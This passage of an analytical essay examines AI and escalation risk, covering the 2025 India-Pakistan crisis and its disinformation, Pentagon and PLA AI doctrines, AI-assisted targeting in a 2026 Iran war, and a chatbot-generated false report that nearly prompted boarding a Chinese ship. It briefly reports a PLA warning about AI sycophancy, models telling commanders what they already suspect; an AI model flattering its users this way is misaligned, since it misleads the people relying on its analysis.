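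Few of these conditions would hold in a war. In May 2025 India deliberately fired BrahMos missiles and other weapons at Pakistan, and damaged the radars that Pakistan would have used to track them. A stray missile on one of those nights would have looked like part of the attack, and if India had taken two days to admit the mistake, the fighting would already have ended.

### Four days in May 2025

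On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in a meadow near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called the attack a false-flag operation, according to BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026). Although fifteen days passed before India struck, the two governments came no closer to agreeing on who was responsible. Christopher Clary notes in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) that India released little evidence connecting Pakistan to the attackers. Most outside governments still accepted India's conclusion because Pakistan had long supported similar groups.

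By 2025, India had spent 25 years looking for ways to punish Pakistan without starting a nuclear war. South Asian Voices, an online magazine, traces the search from a mass mobilisation in 2001 to the Cold Start doctrine of seizing territory quickly to extract concessions, and then to raids in 2016 and an airstrike in 2019. Early on 7 May 2025, India hit nine sites it linked to militants, some deep in Pakistan's heartland. It avoided military targets and called the strikes "focused, measured and non-escalatory". Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft, perhaps as many as four. Clary thinks the fighting could have stopped there, with both sides having made their point.

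The next exchange was the clearest case of inadvertent escalation in the crisis. On the night of 7 May Pakistan apparently sent drones and missiles against Indian bases, in 15 places by India's count, but its military spokesmen denied it. The next morning India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars with Israeli-made drones that home in on radar signals, and said that it was answering "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Pakistanis who believed the denial saw this as a second unprovoked attack, and Pakistan's chief military spokesman said India had "lost the plot". Even those who didn't believe the denial could object that India had hit Lahore and Karachi, the country's largest cities, in return for raids on much smaller ones. Some of Pakistan's elite complained in private that the army should have hit back the night before.

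Drones let each side reply within hours and with less risk to pilots, since neither air force seems to have sent crewed aircraft into the other's airspace. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* reports that Pakistan's attacks grew to 36 locations on 8 May. India's choice of targets mattered as much as the pace, because each radar it destroyed left Pakistan more exposed to a bigger air attack. NATO's planned strikes on Soviet air defences would have had a similar effect in Posen's northern war. Clary points out that the Indian air force had an interest in removing Pakistan's air defences after its own losses on the first day.

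The crisis peaked on the night of 9 May. At about 1:45 a.m. Pakistan's spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles, all of which had landed in India. No evidence supports this. Clary suggests that the claim was either a pretext for Pakistan's own missile attack or the result of misreading signs of a real Indian one. At about 2:30 a.m. India struck Nur Khan airbase, near the capital, and it hit at least ten other sites that night. Pakistan's foreign minister told Reuters that this strike "left us with no option but to retaliate". But India says that it was the one retaliating, because high-speed missiles had begun to hit its airbases more than an hour earlier.

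Nur Khan is just over a mile from the headquarters that plans for Pakistan's nuclear weapons. India knew that the target was politically sensitive, but Clary finds no sign that India was aiming at nuclear facilities. Indian media reported intercepted messages in which Pakistan worried about further attacks on its command systems. If the reports are right, Pakistan had started to see a conventional strike as a sign of a more serious attack, though it did not use nuclear weapons.

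The United States helped end the fighting. On 9 May, before the heaviest strikes, Vice President J. D. Vance received what CNN called "alarming intelligence" and phoned Prime Minister Narendra Modi to warn him of a dramatic escalation. Nobody has said publicly what the intelligence was. A ceasefire followed on 10 May. *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026) notes that India still objects to American claims of mediation because it regards its disputes with Pakistan as bilateral.

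### What people saw online

Two groups collected false claims during the fighting. In *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, Khan, Raj and Khan (2025) examined 437 misleading posts on X. Verified accounts posted 179 of them. Only 73 of the 437, about one in six, carried a Community Note, a correction that users write and vote on. In *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), ISD, a London-based research group, measured how long some of the corrections took. The stadium image below comes from Khan and colleagues, and the other examples come from ISD.

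| Claim | Material | Views | Correction on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian strikes have wrecked Rawalpindi's stadium | AI-made image | 9.6 million | None |
| Pakistan's military spokesman admits losing two jets | AI-altered video | 825,000 | None |
| President Trump threatens to "erase Pakistan" | AI-altered video | 793,000 | Within a day |
| Karachi's port is "in ashes" | Text | 2 million | None |
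| Karachi's port is burning | Film of a plane crash in Philadelphia | 2.9 million | 40 minutes |
| Pakistan has shot down a Rafale jet | Photograph of a different jet that crashed in 2024 | 611,000 | 10 minutes, later removed |
| Pakistan's government promises a "befitting reply" | Clip from a video game | 2.4 million | Over 20 hours |

AI produced the most-viewed fake on this list, but recycled footage was the most common technique on both sides, according to Khan and colleagues. Some false stories did not rely on images, such as Indian television reports that Pakistan's army chief was under arrest and that Indian troops had taken Islamabad. The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict* reports that the video of the Pakistani spokesman reached prime-time debates before anyone exposed it as fake. ISD found that Grok, the chatbot built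 into X, could not keep up when people asked it whether claims were true. A newer model would search better, but it would still have had to choose between the two governments' contradictory accounts, and India took almost a month to confirm that it had lost any jets.

The false story about an attack on Karachi came closest to a real war plan. At least ten Indian channels reported an attack on the port, and on 9 May the port's own account announced "heavy damage". The port later blamed the announcement on a hacker. According to South Asian Voices, India's navy had prepared to strike Karachi but never did. Pakistani officers therefore could not have dismissed the claim as absurd, as Petrov dismissed a warning of five missiles, but they could check it by looking at the harbour.

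### How much AI mattered

Wilfred Wan, a researcher at the Stockholm institute SIPRI, believes that AI-made disinformation could easily have led to a longer conflict and possibly a nuclear confrontation. In *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Wan (2026) cites India's most senior officer, who said that the armed forces had spent 15 per cent of their time countering false news. This took attention away from the fighting, but Wan does not identify any decision that disinformation changed. According to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI report highlights growing nuclear threat as modernisation accelerates*, Wan's colleague Matt Korda blamed both strikes on nuclear-related sites and "third-party disinformation" for the risk of a nuclear crisis. SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, however, found that both sides took "deliberate steps" to keep the conflict conventional, as Newswav's *India, Pakistan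 developing new nuclear weapon delivery systems* (2026) reports.

The public evidence suggests that AI had little effect on the decisions of May 2025. The misunderstanding that did most to drive the fighting was about who had attacked first on the night of 7 May, and it came from an official denial. Most of the fakes described victories and disasters on the ground, which the governments concerned could check. The rumour with the most obvious nuclear content was that India had hit a weapons store in the Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak. It drew on false posts that Khan and colleagues traced to the night of 12 May, two days after the ceasefire. If the same posts had appeared during the strikes on the airbases, Pakistani commanders would still have known whether the store was intact, but Indian and American officials might have expected Pakistan to react as if it had been damaged.

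Most of the falsehoods came from partisans of the two countries, which also doesn't fit Johnson's picture of a hidden outsider. One popular Indian account told its followers to spread any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false". Nobody has identified the hacker at Karachi's port, who may have been a third party.

There are two reasons not to dismiss the danger. Records of what ministers and generals believed that week remain secret, so a fake could have influenced one of them without anyone outside knowing. False news can also add to escalation by angering the public, and nobody has measured that effect. Khan and colleagues assert that online falsehoods contributed to the escalation, but counts of posts and views cannot show that they did. False news might even have reduced the pressure to escalate. BASIC includes face-saving narratives in its account of how the crisis de-escalated, and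 a public that believes it has already won has less reason to demand another strike.

### Since the ceasefire

That benefit may later become a problem, because both governments declared victory and each may expect to win again. *One Year After Pahalgam* (Pervaiz, 2026) compares the two national accounts of the crisis because of what they could mean for the next one. Clary warned in the Reuters story against concluding that the two countries can fight without the conflict becoming nuclear. Pakistan still barred Indian airlines from its airspace in 2026.

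In November 2025, a car bomb killed more than ten people near Delhi's Red Fort, and a suicide bomber killed twelve in Islamabad a day later. Pakistan's prime minister blamed India for the second attack. Neither country struck the other, which shows that a third party's attack does not start a war by itself, even between governments that had fought six months earlier.

Pakistan fought Afghanistan along their border in 2025. In *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms*, Khan, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe the same recycled videos and invented footage of attacks by both sides, and say they continued into 2026. Afghanistan has no nuclear weapons, so a forged video there could lead to deaths without giving either side a reason to fear a disarming strike.

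## Military doctrines built on speed, and AI in the 2026 Iran war

In May 2025, India and Pakistan responded to each other's strikes within hours. The United States and China both want AI to help their forces act even faster. The United States relied heavily on AI in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

### The Pentagon's strategy

On 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a six-page AI strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first", which means redesigning their planning and fighting around AI instead of adding software to existing routines.

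Seven projects lead the effort. The closest to combat is Agent Network, which develops AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) for battle management and decision support. It covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it). Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to try new ways of fighting, and Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years. Project Grant would replace "static postures" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure", which the memo does not define. An opponent might struggle to distinguish such pressure from preparation for an attack.

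Each project had six months to produce a first demonstration, and officials track its speed every month. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to faster fielding, created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law, and told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

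He gives his judgement about safety in one sentence, concluding that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system does what its users intend. The Navy's AI strategy repeats this trade-off, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The memo treats military AI as a race and does not discuss how an opponent in a crisis might react to faster American forces, although its classified annexes may.

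The 30-day deadline is less reckless for tasks that can be tested quickly. A computer can run thousands of tests on labelled satellite images in an afternoon, enough to rule out all but rare failures. Nobody can check a model's predictions of which strike an enemy would interpret as the start of a nuclear war in this way, because there are no known answers to compare them with.

### Rules on reliability and human judgement

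The main existing rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons. It requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites the government's view that "appropriate" is flexible because no single level of judgment suits every weapon. The directive exempts systems that are not weapons, so software that recommends targets to an officer seems to fall outside it, even if the officer approves each recommendation within minutes.

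On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement.

Two former officials view the president's order more favorably in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, who used to oversee responsible AI at the National Security Agency, notes that the order requires AI to be reliable, to work in unexpected conditions and to remain controllable when it goes wrong. Horowitz sees more continuity than change from the Biden years, but wonders whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out the policy.

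Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office responsible for checking such a standard had filled three of its ten posts by February, according to congressional auditors. A Senate committee has since approved a draft bill whose sections on military AI and autonomous weapons would write the requirement for human judgement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

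### China's "intelligentised" warfare

Chinese leaders describe the modernisation of their armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), as a move from machines to networks and then to AI, a stage they call "intelligentisation". *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) connects intelligentisation to two older ideas. "System destruction warfare" means paralysing an enemy by striking its sensors, communications and command posts. "Multi-domain precision warfare" means using AI to find and hit the weak points in those systems.

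Probasco and her colleagues at Georgetown University studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests the PLA published for outside suppliers in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to recognise submarines by their sound, to calculate satellites' orbits precisely enough to track them, and to combine images from drones and satellites to identify targets. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the requests had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months, so they look like experiments. One cannot tell from the requests whether any of the products worked.

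Among the PLA's requests, the most worrying for crisis stability are for software that reads news, social media and business data and predicts where international events are heading. The KGB wanted something similar from RYAN, which had far less data to draw on. In May 2025 such a system would have taken in Indian television's false reports of an attack on Karachi. Probasco and colleagues warn that Washington may have to rethink how it sends signals to Beijing if software helps to interpret them. For example, if an American president moved a carrier away to calm a crisis, the signal would depend on whether the software classified the move as restraint.

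The PLA also hopes that such systems will make up for weak officers. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) reports a search of the PLA's official newspaper, in which articles insisting on a human commander's final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Meanwhile, purges had removed five of the six men China's leader, Xi Jinping, appointed to the top military commission in 2022. Lim argues that officers who have seen their superiors purged will report what the leadership wants to hear, and that software that relies on their reports will repeat it with more apparent authority. Targeting software that relies on sensors is less exposed to this problem.

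Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the newspaper has also warned that AI "sycophancy", the tendency of models to agree with their users, would increase the chance of miscalculation. A commander who already suspected an attack might therefore get a well-argued case for that suspicion from a model.

Chinese scholars write more openly about the risk of escalation than the Pentagon does in its memo. *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed more than 50 Chinese articles, mostly by authors with ties to the PLA or the defence industry. Almost every article that discussed escalation argued that AI would make it harder to control. Some authors feared that an AI race would lead countries to field systems before testing them properly. These concerns depart from official Chinese theory, which holds that China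 can control a military crisis and even benefit from one. But the articles are not official guidance, and Bresnick found no sign that Beijing was about to change its approach.

### Fast plans and offensive plans

Posen calls a doctrine offensive if it aims to disarm the enemy, so speed alone does not make one offensive. By that test, the strategy in Hegseth's memo is not offensive in itself. Most of the memo concerns how fast the Pentagon buys and updates software, and an AI agent that manages a battle could direct the defence of Taiwan as easily as an attack on mainland China.

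System destruction warfare is offensive because it aims to leave the enemy unable to see, communicate or fight back. Chinese planners could answer that they would use it only in a war that someone else had started. That would matter a great deal in assigning blame, but it would not reassure an American commander whose warning satellites had just stopped working. Acton fears that Washington would misread this kind of attack.

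But the American memo has to be judged alongside the doctrine of the forces that receive the software. They already favour the surprise and deep strikes that RAND described, and the United States opened the Iran war with both. Speed targets may also influence which plans officers prefer. Posen and Snyder argued that armed forces have their own reasons for liking the offensive, and a programme that ranks projects by speed favours plans in which acting quickly is an advantage and seldom favours waiting behind good defences.

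### The case for faster decisions

Defenders of speed make a good argument that faster analysis can give leaders more time to think. Suppose leaders have 25 minutes between a missile warning and the last moment at which they could respond. If software cuts the time needed to compare the warning with data from other sensors from 15 minutes to five, the leaders have 20 minutes to think instead of ten. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes a more aggressive version of the claim from Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East. He said in March 2026 that AI helped leaders make better decisions "faster than the enemy can react".

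Better information should also prevent some escalation. An air force that knows which command posts serve nuclear brigades can avoid striking them, and one that can find the right building needs fewer bombs. So far, there is little evidence of this benefit. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early American use of AI for targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm had increased, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. AI may not have caused the increase, since the number and kind of strikes may also have changed. Early experiments also don't establish what a mature system could do.

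The third argument is that falling behind invites attack. In a debate summarised in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, the side defending the strategy argued that technological inferiority was the most dangerous risk and that moving first was the best deterrent. On this view, an imperfect strategy now is better than a perfect one later. Hegseth applied the same reasoning in his sentence about alignment.

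When one side speeds up its attacks, the other often has less time to interpret them. Suppose a government needs 12 hours to learn what an air raid has hit and decide what the enemy meant by it. If raids come once a day, its leaders can understand each one before the next. If software lets the enemy attack every six hours, a second raid arrives while they are still working out the first, and they may mistake the two together for something much larger. They could buy similar software to assess the damage sooner, but it would help them much less in judging the enemy's intent.

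The software does not have to work well to have this effect. Chinese researchers already fear much faster American nuclear decisions, and a government that shares this fear has a reason to shorten its own procedures. Qi (2026) of Peking University, in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, describes the result as winning the race but losing security. Qi thinks the problem is worse than an ordinary security dilemma because both countries want AI to shift the balance in their favour as well as protect what they have.

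Both sides of this argument can be right, because faster understanding and faster attack have opposite effects. Software that checks warnings gives leaders more time without reducing the enemy's, while software that finds and assigns targets leaves the enemy less time unless its owner spends the hours saved on checking. The claim about inferiority also depends on whether a state could still retaliate. One that couldn't would be tempting to attack, but well-hidden missiles preserve a state's ability to retaliate even if its software is a year or two behind.

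### AI targeting in the war with Iran

American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Within a month they had hit 13,000 targets, an average of more than 400 a day. The main AI-enabled platform was the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence and command. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, staff can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

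Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that the military confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through large amounts of data in seconds. Futurism adds that the military kept using a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic during the offensive, although the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The January memo had already directed officials to write "any lawful use" into all AI contracts.

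It is much less clear how carefully people checked the results. The number of targets doesn't show how long each check took. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but if 100 teams had shared the work, each would have had more than two hours per target. Planners may also have examined many of the first targets weeks before. Steven Feldstein, a former American official and a critic of the approach, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review the intelligence behind each strike. The Pentagon has not published figures that would confirm or refute this.

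Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times show that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so these figures are out of date. But a better classifier would still identify a building only by its appearance, and that was not the main difficulty in the war's worst known mistake.

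### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts exceed 170. The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base. Satellite images that The Washington Post (2026) examined with experts show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it later had its own entrances.

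A preliminary American investigation found the United States at fault and suggested that outdated targeting data might have been the cause. An analyst had noted that the building was a school, but no one acted on the note. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* connects the mistake to flaws in the military's intelligence databases and says that some targeting experts hope for an automatic check against public services such as Google Maps. Such a check could have flagged the school for human review.

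Accounts differ on AI's part in the strike. Semafor's sources blamed people, and officials told The New York Times that it was "human error" regardless of how the military had picked the target. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says that the school was on an AI-generated target list but calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Later media reports mentioned over-reliance on AI, old intelligence and ignored warnings. These accounts are compatible if people failed to update a record and software then passed the error on. In that case, the software worked as designed, and the officers who received the target had no more reason to doubt it than the Patriot crews had in 2003.

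The full findings remain secret. The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and lawmakers say the officer in charge submitted a first version of the findings in April. Egypt Independent reports that Central Command, which ran the war, had held on to it since then. In July the Associated Press (2026) still could not establish how many munitions hit the school or compile a complete list of the dead.

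Armed forces made mistakes like this long before AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed sailors. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He thinks AI that copies existing practice will make the same mistakes faster.

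Attacking more targets makes this worse even if nobody becomes careless. In an invented example where one record in 2,000 wrongly lists a civilian building as military, a campaign against 100 targets would probably contain no such mistake, while one against 13,000 would contain six or seven. Militaries could spend some of the time that software saves on looking for old or contradictory records, but according to Lewis, they rarely ask for tools that do this.

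The Minab strike relied on a database record that did not show a wall built in 2015. In a war between nuclear powers, such a record could just as easily fail to show that a conventional command post had begun to serve a nuclear brigade. Iran had no nuclear weapons to lose, and Washington had chosen a large war from the start, so the strike could not test the later steps in Posen's chain. The closest known brush with a nuclear power during the war came from a false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

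Speed also did not win the war quickly. By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that most of the target list had been used up, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks leaders mistook the pace of strikes for progress towards victory. A commander who runs out of approved targets before winning can stop, hit the same places again or ask for new kinds of target. The last option risks escalation because unseen thresholds are likely to lie among the new kinds of target.

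### Chinese firms that track American forces

AI also made American forces easier to see. Before the war and during its first weeks, MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou, China, published detailed accounts of the American build-up. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces* reports that the company used AI to combine satellite images with public signals from ships and aircraft. It followed two American carrier groups on their way to the region and counted the types of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. MizarVision is not part of the PLA but holds a certificate that the PLA requires of its suppliers.

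Some of MizarVision's images appeared to come from Western companies, two of which denied supplying it. A person familiar with its platform said that it had no live access to American satellites. Jing'an Technology, also in Hangzhou, published what it called a recording of communications between two American stealth bombers, then deleted it. American officials doubt that Chinese firms can intercept such communications. Analysts point out that the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January caught Beijing by surprise, although MizarVision claims to have tracked the build-up months in advance.

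If MizarVision's claim is true, the surprise in Beijing illustrates the limits of this kind of visibility. Counting aircraft shows that a government could attack, but the aircraft might be there to threaten an attack and avoid having to make one. Iran could see the build-up in February 2026 too. Visible forces may help a defender prepare, and they make a completely hidden attack harder. In a crisis between nuclear powers, the defender could also conclude from them that an attack is coming and that it should move its missiles or fire them first.

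Private trackers also make it harder to tell whether a government helped with an attack. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that Beijing can benefit from such companies while denying that it directs them. If Iran had used a firm's pictures to hit an American carrier, the United States would have had to decide whether China had helped attack its navy, perhaps without any way to find out in time. No public evidence shows that this happened. The Washington Post reported that Russia was giving Iran targeting information, so after a successful strike the United States could have suspected several helpers, including two nuclear powers.

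## The false intelligence report on a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The mistake came from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen broke the story for CNN on 18 September.

### From a cargo list to a boarding party

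The analyst who wrote the report worked for the Hawaii-based US Special Operations Command Pacific. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and concluded that the cargo included the nuclear parts. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

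Commanders believed the report was accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Armed troops got ready to board and aircraft took off. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report and found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship sailed on.

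All of this comes from anonymous sources, four of whom told CNN about the plan to intercept the ship. In the passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of the four described the troops preparing to board, while one of those two and another source said aircraft were in the air. A single source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon and the analyst's command did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately answer AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The sources gave compatible accounts, which makes an invention unlikely, but they may all have heard parts of the story from the same colleagues. The outlets that picked it up over the next few days mostly repeated CNN, so they add very little corroboration.

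CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The public accounts also leave out the ship's name, owner and destination, the name of the chatbot, and how long the false report circulated before anyone questioned it. They don't identify the officials who found the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst who wrote the report with finding it, but CNN's text credits "officials".

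The chatbot had access to classified intercepts, so it presumably ran on a classified network. It is therefore unlikely to resemble the versions of ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. According to *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), these joined the platform at the end of August, months after the episode, with clearance for sensitive but unclassified information. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools "are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", as quoted in *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (2026) by the newsletter writer Brittiney V.

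It is also unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive calls it a hallucination, the usual word for a model making something up. But the chatbot could also have misjudged a real item on the manifest, or connected the ship with an intercept about another vessel. These mistakes need different checks. Anyone who opened the manifest would notice that an invented item was missing, but it might take an engineer to recognize that a real part was harmless.

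### How a standard report hides weak evidence

Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Writing a competent report used to take training and time, so a well-written one was modest evidence that a trained person had thought about its contents. A language model can put any claim into the same form in seconds, so the format is now almost no evidence of the work behind it. Officers who learned to read reports before these tools existed may still trust it.

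An invented example shows how the doubts can disappear. A manifest lists 40 vacuum pumps, and an intercepted call mentions the ship and an Iranian engineering firm. An analyst asks a chatbot what the pumps could be for, and its answer gives two uses, enriching uranium and packaging food. When the analyst asks for a formal report, the chatbot's draft puts the most serious possibility first, as such reports usually do, and labels it "probable". A staff officer with ten other reports to summarise tells the commander that the ship is carrying nuclear parts. The commander cannot tell that the finding depends on an ambiguous item and a guess about the buyer.

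American intelligence agencies already require analysts to describe how good their sources are and to separate facts from judgements. Those rules help only if someone checks the result, because a model can write the description of sources too. The false report could truthfully have said that its finding drew on "open sources and signals intelligence". Readers would have taken this to mean that two sources agreed about the cargo, but nobody outside the military knows whether the intercepts mentioned the cargo at all.

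Distance probably made it harder to ask questions about the report. The analyst's command covers the Pacific, while the forces preparing to board the ship were in the Middle East, so the people acting on the report are unlikely to have known its author. They could have telephoned, but a finished report gives readers less reason to call than a note attributing the claim to a chatbot does.

American agencies have made similar mistakes without AI. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they issued nearly a hundred reports based on a single defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up his account of mobile biological weapons laboratories. Each report looked like a separate piece of intelligence. AI makes it easier to repeat this mistake by accident. Another of CNN's sources, quoted by Brittiney V., said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." With AI, one analyst can produce a conclusion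 and a polished report on it in the same afternoon.

Governments worried about AI and nuclear weapons have mostly focused on the systems that warn of an attack or transmit launch orders. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that this focus is too narrow, because AI in conventional forces and intelligence work can also give leaders false confidence in what they are told. The false report began with an ordinary analyst, so a rule about launch systems would not have applied.

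### What one warning is worth

Even a good detector's alarms are usually false when it looks for something very rare. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries parts for nuclear weapons, and an AI system flags 95 per cent of those ships but also 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of a million ships, 100 carry such parts and the system flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ships. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged ships, or about 0.9 per cent, carry such parts.

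Odds make it easier to extend the same result to more than one system. Before the flag, the odds that a ship is guilty are 1 to 9,999. A guilty ship is 95 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one (95 per cent divided by 1 per cent), so a flag multiplies the odds by 95, making them 95 to 9,999. If a second system has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first system's, its flag multiplies the odds by 95 again, making them 9,025 to 9,999, or a chance of about 47 per cent. A third independent flag would raise the chance to about 99 per cent.

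| Evidence against the ship | Guilty ships flagged, per million | Harmless ships flagged, per million | Chance that a flagged ship is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system's flag | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| The same flag, repeated in a formal report | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flags from two systems that share a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 90 | 1,090 | 8% |
| Flags from two independent systems | 90 | 100 | 47% |

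The analyst used AI twice, but the second time only to rewrite the first result. In the illustration, an officer who mistook the two results for separate findings would have overestimated the probability that the ship was guilty by a factor of about fifty. Asking the same chatbot again would not help much, because it would probably repeat a mistake that came from its training or the manifest.

The third row of the table is probably closer to what happens when an office buys a second AI system as a check, because two different models may read the same mistranslated manifest. If shared errors like this cause only a tenth of the first system's false alarms, the chance of guilt after two flags falls from 47 per cent to 8 per cent. A photograph of the cargo being loaded would be a much better check, since a bad translation cannot affect it.

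Nobody has published the real error rates. A more accurate model would help less than one might expect. If it wrongly flagged one harmless ship in 1,000 instead of one in 100, about nine in ten of its flags would still be wrong.

The starting estimate of how likely the ship is to carry nuclear parts matters more. Analysts don't choose ships at random, and they may already have good reason to suspect one that trades with Iran in wartime. If one such ship in 100 carries nuclear parts, a single flag from the chatbot raises the chance to about 49 per cent. But the analyst has to avoid counting the same suspicion twice. If the ship attracted attention because of where it was going, and the chatbot flagged it largely for the same reason, the flag is much weaker evidence than one would calculate from the error rates.

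A 0.9 per cent chance that the cargo is nuclear is still worth following up, and it is about 94 times the chance before the flag. Officials could ask a specialist to read the manifest, look up the exporter or check the port's records, which would take a few hours. Sending armed troops onto a Chinese ship would also settle the question, but the consequences would be much worse if the cargo was not nuclear.

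### Whether it "almost started a war"

Raw Story's *‘Truly alarming’* (2026) put the claim about a war in its headline on the day the story came out. CNN was more cautious, saying that an operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked growing into an armed conflict. That would have required the troops to board the vessel, China to respond with force instead of a protest, and the United States to use force in return.

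American forces stopped many ships in 2026 without starting another war. In June they boarded the *Davina*, a sanctioned tanker, in the Indian Ocean, according to Reuters' *US Forces Board Sanctioned Tanker in Indian Ocean, Pentagon Says* (2026). The same month an American aircraft fired into the engine room of the *Settebello*, a tanker trying to get through the American blockade of Iran. Indian officials said three Indian sailors died. An American official said the crew had ignored nearly 60 spoken warnings over two weeks, according to Toropin's *Disabled oil tanker received dozens of warnings before US opened fire* (2026). By 11 August, Central Command had turned back 55 commercial ships, disabled three and boarded two, according to MarineLink's *U.S. Fires to Disable Panama-Flag Ship Accused of Violating Iran Blockade* (2026).

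These cases are a poor guide to how China would have reacted. The *Davina* was stateless, so no government could complain that the Americans had boarded one of its ships. The *Settebello* sailed under the flag of Palau, a Pacific island state that relies on the United States for its defence.

A boarding in late 2025 is a closer parallel. According to Brittiney V's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, American special forces stopped a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized Chinese-made components that officials believed were bound for Iran's missile programme. The parts had both civilian and military uses. The Americans let the ship go, and no war followed. But they had found something to seize, the ship may not have been Chinese, and the United States was not yet fighting its 2026 war with Iran.

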